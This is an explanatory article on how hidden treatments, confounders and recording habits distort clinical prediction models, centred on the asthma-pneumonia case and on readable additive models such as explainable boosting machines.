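# Detecting proxy confounding in clinical machine-learning models by inspection and intelligible models

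## Clinical prediction models, confounders and proxies

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns facts about a patient into an estimated probability of a health outcome. Researchers publish thousands of them a year. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that a condition is present now, and prognostic models estimate the probability of a future event, such as a heart attack within ten years. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report such models, cites the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX score for fractures as well-known examples. Doctors use the models mainly to support decisions, such as whether to order more tests or start a treatment.

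Developers of clinical prediction models usually choose inputs because they improve the predictions. An input can do that just because it is correlated with something the model never receives, such as the treatment that followed or the hospital that took a scan. In the fitted model, the input then appears to have an effect that actually belongs to the missing variable. Here, "proxy confounding" refers to all such cases. The predictions stay accurate while the correlation holds but can go wrong when it changes, for instance because doctors act on the predictions or the model is used at another hospital.

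### The parts of a prediction model

Take a model of death in hospital among patients with pneumonia. Its parts, with invented figures, are these:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A recorded fact about the patient | Age 71 |
| Label | The recorded outcome that the model learns to predict | Died in hospital: yes or no |
| Training set | Past patients whose inputs and labels developers use to fit the model | 8,000 past admissions |
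| Held-out test set | Past patients whom developers keep out of the fitting and use to check the predictions | Another 2,000 admissions |
| Predicted risk | The model's estimate of the probability of the outcome | 10% for this patient |
| Log odds | The natural logarithm of the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence | A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, or log odds of −2.2 |
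| AUC | The probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance | At 0.80, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk in 80 of 100 such pairs |

Many models add up the contributions of their inputs in log odds, because a sum can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Adding 0.69 to the log odds doubles the odds. This raises a 10% risk to 18% and a 50% risk to 67%, so the same contribution adds a different number of percentage points depending on the patient's starting risk.

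AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Doubling every patient's predicted odds would not change the AUC, but it would make accurate risk estimates too high. Researchers therefore also check calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and patients' actual outcomes.

### Medical records as a by-product of care

Clinical models are trained on records that hospitals keep to treat patients and bill for the treatment. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, distinguish the disease process from the observations that staff record. In a heart attack, for example, the core event is the death of heart muscle, which nobody observes directly in ordinary clinical care. The record instead contains test results, images, medication lists, billing codes and notes.

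Staff decide which of these observations to make, when to make them and how. A clinician often orders a test because she suspects an abnormal result, so patients with a result on file differ from patients without one, whatever the result. A flexible model can exploit such patterns, including which doctor ordered a test or whether the laboratory ran it at a weekend. Lasko and colleagues object to calling this cheating, because a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the film and why.

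The label also reflects the care patients received. Whether a patient survives pneumonia depends on both the infection and the treatment, and a record of survival does not separate their effects.

### Confounders, mediators and other misleading associations

A confounder is a variable that influences both an input and the outcome, and so creates or distorts the association between them. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk, fitted to the records of over 400,000 primary-care patients. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a risk of 11%. For the same woman without the medication, it predicts 8%. The likely explanation is past hypertension, which the model leaves out. Past hypertension leads doctors to prescribe the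 medication and also raises cardiovascular risk, so the lower prediction is not a reason for her to stop taking it.

The medication entry in that model is a proxy, an input that predicts the outcome because it is correlated with another variable that matters. Some proxies are deliberate. For example, a head and neck cancer model built on UK Biobank, a large volunteer study, used the deprivation score of each participant's neighbourhood to represent socio-economic status. Van Geloven and colleagues note that the score may not fully capture an individual's own status.

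A mediator lies on the path from an input to the outcome. The most important mediator in medicine is treatment. When a condition alarms doctors, they treat the patient early, which improves survival. If the model's inputs include the condition but not the treatment, the condition looks protective, as asthma did in models of pneumonia deaths.

Mediators can also mislead when the model includes them. A British study of covid-19 deaths, using the records of more than 17 million adults, estimated a lower hazard of death for current smokers than for non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it could have attributed part of the harm of smoking to the disease. Including the disease may also have distorted the comparison in a second way. Non-smokers with respiratory disease are more likely than smokers with it to have some other cause, perhaps a genetic one,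 and if that cause also raises the risk of dying from covid-19, smokers look better by comparison. The paper warned against a causal reading, but policy-makers in France still came close to leaving smokers out of their shielding measures.

A selection effect arises from who gets into the data. Suppose developers train a model of covid-19 infection on the users of a phone app, and that people who exercise little are especially likely to use the app, as are people with symptoms or recent contact with an infected person. An active person who uses the app then probably has symptoms or has had such contact. Exercise is therefore associated with infection among app users, even if it has no effect on infection in the population.

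*Label leakage unmasked* defines label leakage as occurring when an input reveals the outcome because it derives from the outcome or lies causally downstream of it. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from the billing codes of the same admission, which coders finalise only after discharge. The codes with the largest weights included those for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published models that used two popular public datasets to predict events within an admission, 37 used billing codes from that same admission.

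A shortcut is a prediction rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental correlation changes. For example, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) reports that image models for skin cancer have relied on the rulers that doctors placed beside lesions. An input can be a proxy because of its relation to other variables in the data, but it becomes part of a shortcut only if the trained model learns a rule that relies on it.

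Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, observe that machine-learning researchers use "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "confounder" for the same phenomenon. Epidemiologists use "confounder" more strictly and would not call a treatment that follows from a condition a confounder of that condition. Proxy confounding is an umbrella term meant to cover both true confounders and hidden mediators such as this treatment, because in both cases the model attributes another variable's effect to an input.

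### The omitted-variable formula

For a linear model, simple algebra gives the size of the misattribution:

fitted effect = own effect + (effect of the missing variable × its slope on the input)

The "own effect" is the coefficient that the input would have if the model also contained the missing variable. The slope is the average change in the missing variable for each one-unit increase in the input. If the input is whether a patient has a condition and the missing variable is whether the patient received a treatment, the slope is the share of patients with the condition who were treated minus the share of patients without it who were treated.

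The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the result under the name of Cochran's formula; econometricians know it as the omitted-variable bias formula. Let $y$ be the outcome, $x$ the input and $u$ the missing variable. The full regression is

$$y = a + bx + cu + e$$

and a regression of the missing variable on the input is

$$u = k + dx + r$$

Substituting the second line into the first gives

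$$y = (a + ck) + (b + cd)x + (cr + e)$$

Least squares leaves remainders $e$ and $r$ that are uncorrelated with $x$, so the slope on $x$ in the regression without $u$ is exactly $b + cd$.

Suppose a condition raises the risk of death by 5 percentage points, and a treatment that the model never receives lowers it by 10. Doctors treat 90% of patients with the condition and 10% of the others, a slope of 0.8. The fitted effect is 5 + (−10 × 0.8) = −3. A condition that endangers patients comes out as protective. Starting from a risk of 20% for an untreated patient without the condition, the invented hospital looks like this:

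| Patients | Share treated | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Average risk on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 90% | 25% | 15% | 16% |
| Without it | 10% | 20% | 10% | 19% |

The sign flips once the slope exceeds 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two parts cancel and the condition appears to have no effect, which a reader of the model would find much harder to notice than a negative coefficient on a dangerous illness. The misattribution disappears only if the missing variable has no effect of its own or its slope on the input is zero.

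The derivation makes no assumptions about causes, so the same equation applies whether past hypertension led to a prescription or a condition led to treatment. Researchers call the second term bias in the hypertension case and an indirect effect in the treatment case. Someone who knows how the hospital works has to decide which case applies, because the fitted numbers are not enough to distinguish them.

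A missing variable can also bias flexible models. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the analysis to models in which the recorded variables enter through any function, and finds that the more of the outcome those variables explain, the less bias a missing variable can cause.

For logistic models, which add up contributions in log odds, the formula holds only approximately. Suppose that half of all patients have some unrecorded trait, and that researchers assign an exposure at random. The exposure raises risk from 10% to 50% in patients without the trait and from 50% to 90% in patients with it. The odds ratio, the factor by which the exposure multiplies the odds, is 9 in both groups. Across all patients, the exposure raises risk from 30% to 70%, an odds ratio of only 5.4. Omitting the trait therefore changes the coefficient, even though random assignment rules out confounding. The difference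 in risk is 40 percentage points in each group and across all patients.

Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* stresses that it appears even in an ideal randomised trial of any size. As in the example, leaving out a predictor that is unrelated to the input usually pulls a logistic estimate towards zero, according to *Effects of Omitting Non-confounding Predictors From General Relative-Risk Models for Binary Outcomes*. This undermines the common rule of diagnosing confounding when adding a variable moves a coefficient by more than 10%. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, showed by simulation that this change can overstate or understate the confounding. The direction of the confounding itself still followed the product in the linear formula, upward when the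 confounder's links to input and outcome had the same sign and downward when the signs differed.

### Why a held-out test from the same hospital misses the problem

Developers commonly split one hospital's records, fit the model on one part and test it on the other. The split guards against overfitting, in which a model relies on patterns that occur in the training set only by chance. It does not reveal a proxy, because the pattern behind a proxy occurs in both parts. In the invented hospital, doctors treated about 90% of the patients with the condition in both the training and test sets, so the model's predicted risks of 16% and 19% match the death rates in the test set.

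A model that relies on the proxy scores better on the test. A rival model that added the condition's own effect of +5 points to the 19% for other patients would predict 24% for patients with the condition. That is 8 points too high, so the rival would score worse.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The moons have fewer white pixels than the stars, and each kind of object usually appears in particular places. A network could therefore classify by shape, white pixel count or location, and all three rules would pass a test on pictures from the same source. A standard network trained on this dataset learned to classify by location. Distinguishing between the rules requires test pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures. For instance, randomising the size of the objects makes pixel count an unreliable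 guide.

The billing-code models of Ramadan and colleagues show that a high score can guarantee little. On held-out admissions to the same hospital, they reached AUCs between 0.971 and 0.976, better than published models with far more inputs. The researchers split the admissions by date and removed from the test set any patient who also appeared in the training set. Neither precaution removed the leak, because test patients' codes also included brain death and palliative care.

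A test at another hospital is stronger if the correlation differs there. Lasko and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which a model does worse at a second site, recovers when developers add that site's data to the training set, and can then drop almost to chance at a third. But if both hospitals give the same early treatment to the same kinds of patients, the hypothetical model above also passes the external test.

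The score alone cannot show whether a model relies on a proxy or confounder, so somebody has to inspect the model. An intelligible model is one whose full workings a person can read, such as a sum of plotted terms. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate method computes after training, such as a heat map laid over an X-ray.

### Risk under current care and risk under changed care

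Whether the −3 in the worked example is an error depends on what the model is meant to predict. Van Geloven and colleagues distinguish the risk "under current care" from a prediction under intervention. The risk under current care, $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, is a patient's risk if doctors keep treating similar patients as they did in the training data. A prediction under intervention gives the risk if doctors give or withhold a particular treatment, $P(Y_t=1 \mid X=x)$, where $Y_t$ is the outcome with the treatment set to $t$.

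In the invented hospital, patients with the condition have a 16% risk of death under current care, compared with 19% for patients without it. If doctors withheld the treatment from everyone, patients with the condition would have the higher risk, 25% compared with 20%. An ordinary prediction model estimates risk under current care, which is enough for a hospital to forecast deaths, but a doctor deciding whom to send home untreated needs to know the risk without treatment.

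Real models raise the same difficulty. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* describes British guidelines that advise doctors to consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for anyone whose ten-year cardiovascular risk exceeds 10% on the QRISK score. The developers of QRISK3, a recent version, ignored statins that patients started during follow-up. A person may therefore score low because similar patients went on to take statins.

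Adding treatment as an input does not fix the problem if the reasons for treatment are missing, as the blood-pressure example shows. Fitting the model only to untreated patients also fails, because those patients went untreated for reasons and so do not represent the people for whom the decision is still open. The opposite mistake is common in studies of ECMO, a heart-lung bypass therapy for the critically ill. A review that van Geloven and colleagues cite found 58 prognostic studies, all restricted to patients who received ECMO, and 11 of them were presented as supporting the decision to start it.

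A model can harm patients and still predict accurately. In *From algorithms to action* (2024), van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues imagine a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter survival, so a clinician might withhold palliative radiotherapy from them as futile. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who would have benefited most miss the treatment and die sooner. Their deaths match the model's prediction, so it still appears accurate.

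Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens in a simplified setting with one yes-or-no input and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. A rise in AUC after a hospital adopts a model can accompany harm or benefit, depending on the past policy and on who now gets the treatment. AUC can also fall when patients benefit. If the model directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously went without it, fewer of them die, so the model's original risk ranking matches outcomes less well. They also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after adoption has changed no outcomes, and so was useless for the treatment decision.

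Prediction under intervention requires data in which nothing unrecorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Randomised trials meet this condition by design, but most are too small to cover many patient characteristics. Routine records meet it only if they contain every such influence. If one is missing, special methods can sometimes compensate, but they require further assumptions. A larger dataset or a more flexible algorithm does not help.

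## Treatment as the hidden variable: asthma in the pneumonia models

The best-known case of a treatment distorting a clinical prediction model comes from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh. Pneumonia specialists and machine-learning researchers built models to predict the risk of death in patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital), so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. Several of the models associated asthma with a lower risk of death, although doctors consider it a serious danger in pneumonia.

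### The study and its two datasets

The first dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts chose the roughly 46 inputs, which included age, existing diseases such as asthma, vital signs, laboratory results and X-ray findings. None of the inputs recorded treatment after admission. The researchers fitted their models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

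Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, applied a rule learner to these records, a program that searches for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk". Maximising accuracy did not work, because almost nine in ten patients survive. The most accurate set of rules put 98.9% of the test patients in the low-risk group, and 9.8% of that group died. The researchers therefore treated a death in the low-risk group as a worse error than a survivor in the high-risk group. When they weighted the first error 30 times as heavily as the second, the low-risk group shrank to 34.9% of patients and its death rate fell to 1.0%, about the level that the project's doctors wanted.

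*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the same patients. Besides the rule learner, these were logistic regression, a neural network, a simple Bayesian classifier, two methods based on networks of probabilistic dependencies, a probabilistic decision tree and a method that looks up the most similar past patients. The researchers used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, from 10% to 60% of the total, and counted the deaths among them. At any percentage, the death rates among the patients each model selected were within one percentage point of each other. To show a real difference between logistic regression and another method, the researchers would have needed between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients, depending on the method and the percentage.

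Later accounts of the project quote a much larger gap, with an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures come from the second dataset, which held 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Canada, some treated in hospital and some at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compared 11 models on this dataset. The label, "dire outcome", was also broader than death. It covered death within 30 days, a severe complication, or an initial admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, respiratory or cardiac arrest, or shock. In the test set, 57% of the dire outcomes did not involve a death.

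The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of different sizes:

| Training patients | AUC, neural network | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.836 | 0.818 | 0.814 |
| 800 | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| 1,200 | 0.866 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| 1,601 | 0.863 | 0.774 | 0.851 |

The well-known gap between the neural network and logistic regression is in the last row. It was less than half as large with 1,200 training patients, and it grew mostly because logistic regression got worse with more data. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the procedure for choosing the regression's inputs may have been the cause. The rule learner, whose output a person can read, performed so similarly to the neural network that the difference could be due to chance. This project therefore involved less of a trade-off between accuracy and readability than a reader would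 infer from the two quoted numbers.

### The asthma rule and the decision about the neural network

Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper includes a rule about asthma. The story reached a wide audience through *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Rich Caruana had trained neural networks for the original project. According to the 2015 paper, the rule learner found in one of the datasets that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than the general population.

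The account does not specify which dataset the rule came from. It was probably the first, because the 35 rules in the 2005 paper use 22 variables and asthma does not appear to be among them. This matters for explaining the rule because the first dataset contained only patients whom doctors had already admitted.

The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to the intensive care unit, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than patients whose condition had caused less alarm. In the terms of the previous section, intensive care was a mediator missing from the model's inputs.

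The neural network had almost certainly picked up the same pattern, because it learned from the same records, but nobody could confirm this by reading the network. Cooper and colleagues counted about 600 weights in the 1997 version and noted how hard it was to see what such a network had learned. The team considered several ways to repair its predictions for asthmatics. Caruana and colleagues stress that the team set the network aside because it might contain other patterns of the same kind, not because of the asthma problem. In their hypothetical example, doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, so the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and advised against admitting them. The rule learner had not produced a rule about pregnancy, so nobody would have known to look for this problem.

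The team went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

This caution may have had a drawback. In the 2005 test set, doctors had sent 280 patients home, and five of them (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The neural network would have admitted 18 of the 280, including three of the five. Although the numbers are tiny, this result suggests that the network could have spotted some patients whom doctors wrongly sent home.

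### The 2015 refit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reused the data on the 14,199 patients, with the same training and test sets. They fitted an additive model, which gives each input its own readable curve, and added terms for ten pairs of inputs. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is hard to read.

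The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which had gone unnoticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that doctors also see these patients earlier and treat them more aggressively. They recommend investigating further before removing or changing the terms.

The 1997 list of inputs complicates this suspicion. It describes the chest-pain entry as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If this is the same input, it may describe a symptom of the current illness rather than an old heart complaint that had already brought the patient under a doctor's care. Such pain could still send people to hospital sooner.

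The model also received the number of diseases each patient had, which counts both chronic lung disease and asthma. Suppose each extra disease adds 0.10 to the log odds of death, but chronic lung disease adds nothing. The lung-disease term must then be −0.10 to cancel the increase from the count. A disease that is less dangerous than the average disease on the list can therefore get a negative term even if its patients receive no special care. A reader has to add the two terms to find out whether the model assigns lung patients a lower risk.

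### How better care reverses the comparison

A second invented hospital treats 10,000 patients with pneumonia, of whom 1,000 have asthma. Doctors give intensive care to 900 of the patients with asthma and 900 of the other 9,000.

| Patients | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 54 of 900 (6%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |
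| 9,000 without asthma | 36 of 900 (4%) | 972 of 8,100 (12%) | 1,008 of 9,000 (11.2%) |

At each level of care, asthmatics die more often than other patients. Overall they die less often, because 90% of them receive the level of care with lower death rates, compared with 10% of other patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A logistic model with asthma as its only input would give it a weight of −0.46, which cuts the predicted odds of death by more than a third.

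If asthmatics received intensive care at the same 10% rate as other patients, 18.6% of asthmatics would die. The two groups would have equal overall death rates if 63% of asthmatics received intensive care, and above that share asthma would look protective.

These calculations assume that the 900 asthmatics in intensive care would have died at the 20% rate without it. In practice, doctors choose whom to send there. If they picked the sickest asthmatics, the death rate without intensive care would have been above 20%, and if they also sent mild cases as a precaution, it could have been lower. To estimate that rate from a real table like this one, we would need to know how ill the patients in each cell were.

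### Testing the argument against the model

The argument against using such a model to decide admissions has three premises, some better supported than others: that asthma is associated with survival in the data, that the care asthmatics received produced this association, and that using the model this way would take that care away.

The association in the 1980s records is fairly secure, because rules, logistic regression and the additive model all found it. These are not independent confirmations, since at least the additive model and probably all three learned from the same patients. The published accounts also don't give how many of the 14,199 patients had asthma or what share of those with asthma died, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

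The claim about care rests on the judgement of the project's doctors. Caruana and colleagues presented it as fact in 2015, but Caruana's 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says the doctors concluded that most asthmatics "probably" went straight into hospital, or possibly even into intensive care. Neither account reports how many asthmatics received intensive care or compares death rates at the same level of care.

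The abstract also mentions earlier arrival. People with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner when it gets worse. Caruana combines the two explanations, but they have different implications for triage. Sending asthmatics home removes the benefit of intensive care but not of having come early, so the model's low predictions would be less dangerous if early arrival explained the whole pattern. Early arrival would also have to act through differences in severity that the inputs miss, because the models already adjust for breathing rate, blood oxygen and other signs of how ill a patient is.

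The first dataset contains only patients admitted to hospital, which suggests another explanation for the asthmatics' lower death rate. Admission alone does not distinguish them from the other patients, but doctors may have admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia as a precaution while sending similar patients without asthma home. The asthmatics in the dataset would then have been less ill on average than the other inpatients, and would have died less often even with identical treatment. This is a selection effect, like that of the covid-19 app users in the previous section. The 46 inputs reduce it to the extent that they capture severity.

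The timing of the measurements makes these explanations harder to separate. The 1997 paper describes the inputs as findings at initial presentation, but the database recorded the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital. Prompt treatment could therefore have improved some of the recorded values as well as the outcome.

Researchers could have checked part of this with the project's second dataset, which recorded whether patients stayed at home or in hospital and whether they received intensive care. The 2005 neural network was trained to predict these as extra outcomes alongside the main one, but never received them as inputs. Comparing asthmatics with other patients who received the same level of care and had similar signs of severity on arrival would not have been conclusive, but it would have been better evidence than recollection of usual practice. The ideal test would assign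 patients at random to hospital or home, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home.

The remaining premise, that triage would withdraw the care, follows closely from the project's purpose. All the project's inpatient models depended on the assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. The 1997 paper states this assumption openly, and Ambrosino and colleagues had made it two years earlier. Asthma is a counterexample if hospital care is the reason for the low death rate. The second dataset reduced the problem but did not remove it. The 2005 network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, but doctors had treated 132 of them in hospital, and nobody knows how those 132 would have fared at home. The researchers argued that the assumption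 was more plausible for patients at very low risk, and that the network had adjusted for many other differences between patients.

A negative asthma term would change decisions near the threshold for sending patients home, though an asthmatic with dangerously low blood pressure would still get a high prediction. Suppose the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 1%, and an asthmatic's other findings give a risk of 1.5%. The weight of −0.46 from the invented table lowers the prediction to just under 1%, so the patient goes home. In that table, asthma without intensive care multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. If 1.5% is the correct risk for a similar patient without asthma who is sent home, the asthmatic's true risk at home is about 2.7%.

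Doctors might also overrule the model, which was meant to help them when they were uncertain. Any doctor who knew that asthma was dangerous could disregard a low predicted risk. This protection is weaker when the prediction combines dozens of inputs and doctors cannot see how much asthma lowered it.

Before relying on such an aid, Cooper and colleagues wanted a trial comparing clinicians who had access to it with clinicians who did not. The 2005 paper cites a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients. In that trial, giving clinicians a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. This is evidence that a prediction model can help with admissions, but an average over all patients can hide harm to a small group. A trial would have to report results for asthmatics separately to rule out harm to them.

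### The same model for an insurer and for triage

Caruana does not regard the association between asthma and survival as an error in itself. In slides from another talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), he judged the unrepaired model good for health insurers but in need of repair before use in hospital admissions.

An insurer wants to predict how many of its customers will die under usual treatment and what their care will cost. In the invented hospital, the correct forecast for 1,000 asthmatics is 74 deaths. If the insurer instead used the 20% death rate for patients without intensive care, it would expect 200 deaths and set aside the wrong amount of money for the survivors' future care. The repair that makes the model safer for triage would therefore make the insurer's forecasts less accurate.

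A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs the predictions under intervention, which are 6% with intensive care and 20% without. The 7.4% is an average of the two, weighted by how often doctors chose each in the past.

The type of organisation matters less than whether its decisions change patients' care. A hospital can safely use the 7.4% figure to estimate how many deaths to expect next winter. An insurer that used it to refuse payment for asthmatics' intensive care would cause the same harm as a careless admissions office. Even a forecast that doesn't influence care becomes outdated if doctors change their practice for other reasons, such as a shortage of intensive care beds.

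### What happens once the predictions steer care

Suppose the invented hospital adopts the model and stops giving asthmatics intensive care. If the 20% rate applies to all of them, 200 die instead of 74. The model predicted a death rate of 7.4%, so it is now badly calibrated for asthmatics. If asthma is its only input, its AUC falls from 0.52 to 0.46, which is worse than chance.

This makes the asthma case different from the self-fulfilling lung-cancer example in the previous section, where the patients' deaths matched the prediction. In the asthma case, the hospital withdraws care from patients predicted to survive, and the resulting deaths contradict the prediction. A hospital that keeps checking predictions against outcomes could notice the problem, but only after patients had died. It would also have to follow the patients it sent home. The first pneumonia dataset recorded only deaths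 in hospital, so similar records would miss the death of an asthmatic at home.

The pneumonia data may also contain a self-fulfilling pattern. In the 2015 model, predicted risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump may be an artefact, because the estimates are less certain at those ages, or that practitioners may treat patients over 85 differently, consciously or not, in a way that makes them more likely to die. If the second explanation is right, a hospital that used the model to reserve scarce intensive care beds for patients with better prospects would give the oldest patients even less care, and more of them would die, in line with the high predictions.

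Refitting the model on newer records would not reliably solve either problem. For the oldest patients, the new records would confirm the high risk, which would encourage the hospital to keep withholding care. For asthmatics, records from the period without intensive care would make asthma look dangerous, so the hospital would use the refitted model to send them back to intensive care. Their death rate would then fall, and the next refit could again associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia.

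## Models that can be read term by term

Caruana and colleagues could see the asthma problem in their 2015 model because the model is additive. It calculates a patient's risk by adding separate terms, most of which depend on a single input. A plot of one such term, called a risk curve, shows how much each value of the input adds to the predicted risk. Hidden treatments and recording habits often leave recognisable shapes in these curves, and researchers have developed statistical tests that search for these shapes automatically.

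### The equations

A generalized additive model (GAM) has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $E[y]$ is the probability of the outcome and $g$ converts it into log odds. The baseline score $\beta_0$ is the same for every patient, and $f_j$ is the function the model has learned for input $x_j$. Logistic regression is the special case where every function is a straight line. A GAM can also learn curves, such as one for body temperature that is low in the normal range and rises on both sides.

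A sum of single-input functions cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Caruana and colleagues therefore added functions of pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

A reader can view a pair term as a coloured grid with one input along each side. In the pneumonia model, the grid for age and cancer shows risk rising with age among patients without cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest adults have the highest risk, perhaps because some of them have had the disease since childhood.

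### Fitting by boosted trees

Statisticians originally fitted GAMs with splines, smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. Caruana and colleagues used boosted decision trees, a method now available in the open-source package InterpretML as the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

Fitting starts with the same baseline score for every patient. The algorithm takes the first input, say age, and fits a small decision tree to the errors in the current predictions. The tree contains only a few questions about age, such as whether the patient is over 67. The algorithm adds a fraction of the tree's output to the age function, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next input. It cycles through the inputs repeatedly until the predictions stop improving for a separate set of patients. Each tree uses only one input, so the sum of the age trees depends on age alone. The graph of this sum looks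 like a staircase with many small steps.

Fitting the inputs in turn helps keep proxies visible. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared this with a greedy version that always picks the most informative input next. The greedy version puts most of the weight on a few strong inputs, and the curves for weaker inputs correlated with them can be almost flat.

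To make the curves more stable, the researchers repeat the whole procedure on random resamples of the training data and average the results, a method called bagging. They used 100 resamples for the pneumonia model. The spread of the 100 curves at each age also gives error bars, which tend to be wide where there are few patients.

The algorithm chooses pair terms after fitting the single-input functions. The 46 pneumonia inputs form 1,035 possible pairs. The algorithm ranks them by how well they explain the remaining errors, and cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and checks it on the rest, determines how many to keep. The pneumonia model has ten pair terms. A function of age and cancer can reproduce any effect of age alone, so if the algorithm fitted both kinds of term together, part of the age effect could end up in the age-cancer grid, where a reader of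 the age curve would miss it. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) describes two solutions: freezing the single-input functions before fitting the pairs, or moving the misplaced effects back afterwards.

One ambiguity remains, because the data determine only the sum of the terms. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that adding a constant to one function and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Caruana and colleagues remove this ambiguity by shifting each term so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive value then means that the input adds more to the patient's score than it does on average. Deleting a term also leaves the average score unchanged, although the average probability may move slightly because probabilities are not proportional to log odds.

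Centring affects how to read yes-or-no inputs. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease that lowers the log odds by 0.30. The centred term is −0.27 for patients with the disease and +0.03 for everyone else. The disease's effect is the difference between the two values.

### Working out one prediction

For a baseline risk of 10%, the baseline score is the log odds of 0.10, or −2.197. In the pneumonia model, an age of 86 contributes about +0.35. If a patient's other terms add up to zero, the total score is

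$$-2.197 + 0.35 = -1.847$$

and the predicted risk is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1.847}} \approx 13.6\%$$

A patient under 50 gets −0.27 for age, so the same calculation gives 7.8%.

The age term of +0.35 raises the predicted risk by 3.6 percentage points in this patient, but by more in a sicker one. For example, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the score. If it adds exactly one, the age term raises the predicted risk from 23.2% to 30.0%, or by 6.8 percentage points.

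### Accuracy compared with less readable models

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues compared additive models with other methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which discharged patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These were the AUCs:

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
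| Additive model with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Pair terms added less than 0.004 to the AUC in both tasks. Most of the gain over logistic regression came from more flexible curves. In the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided each measurement into bands, such as ages 84 to 88, for the regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its lead over the regression.

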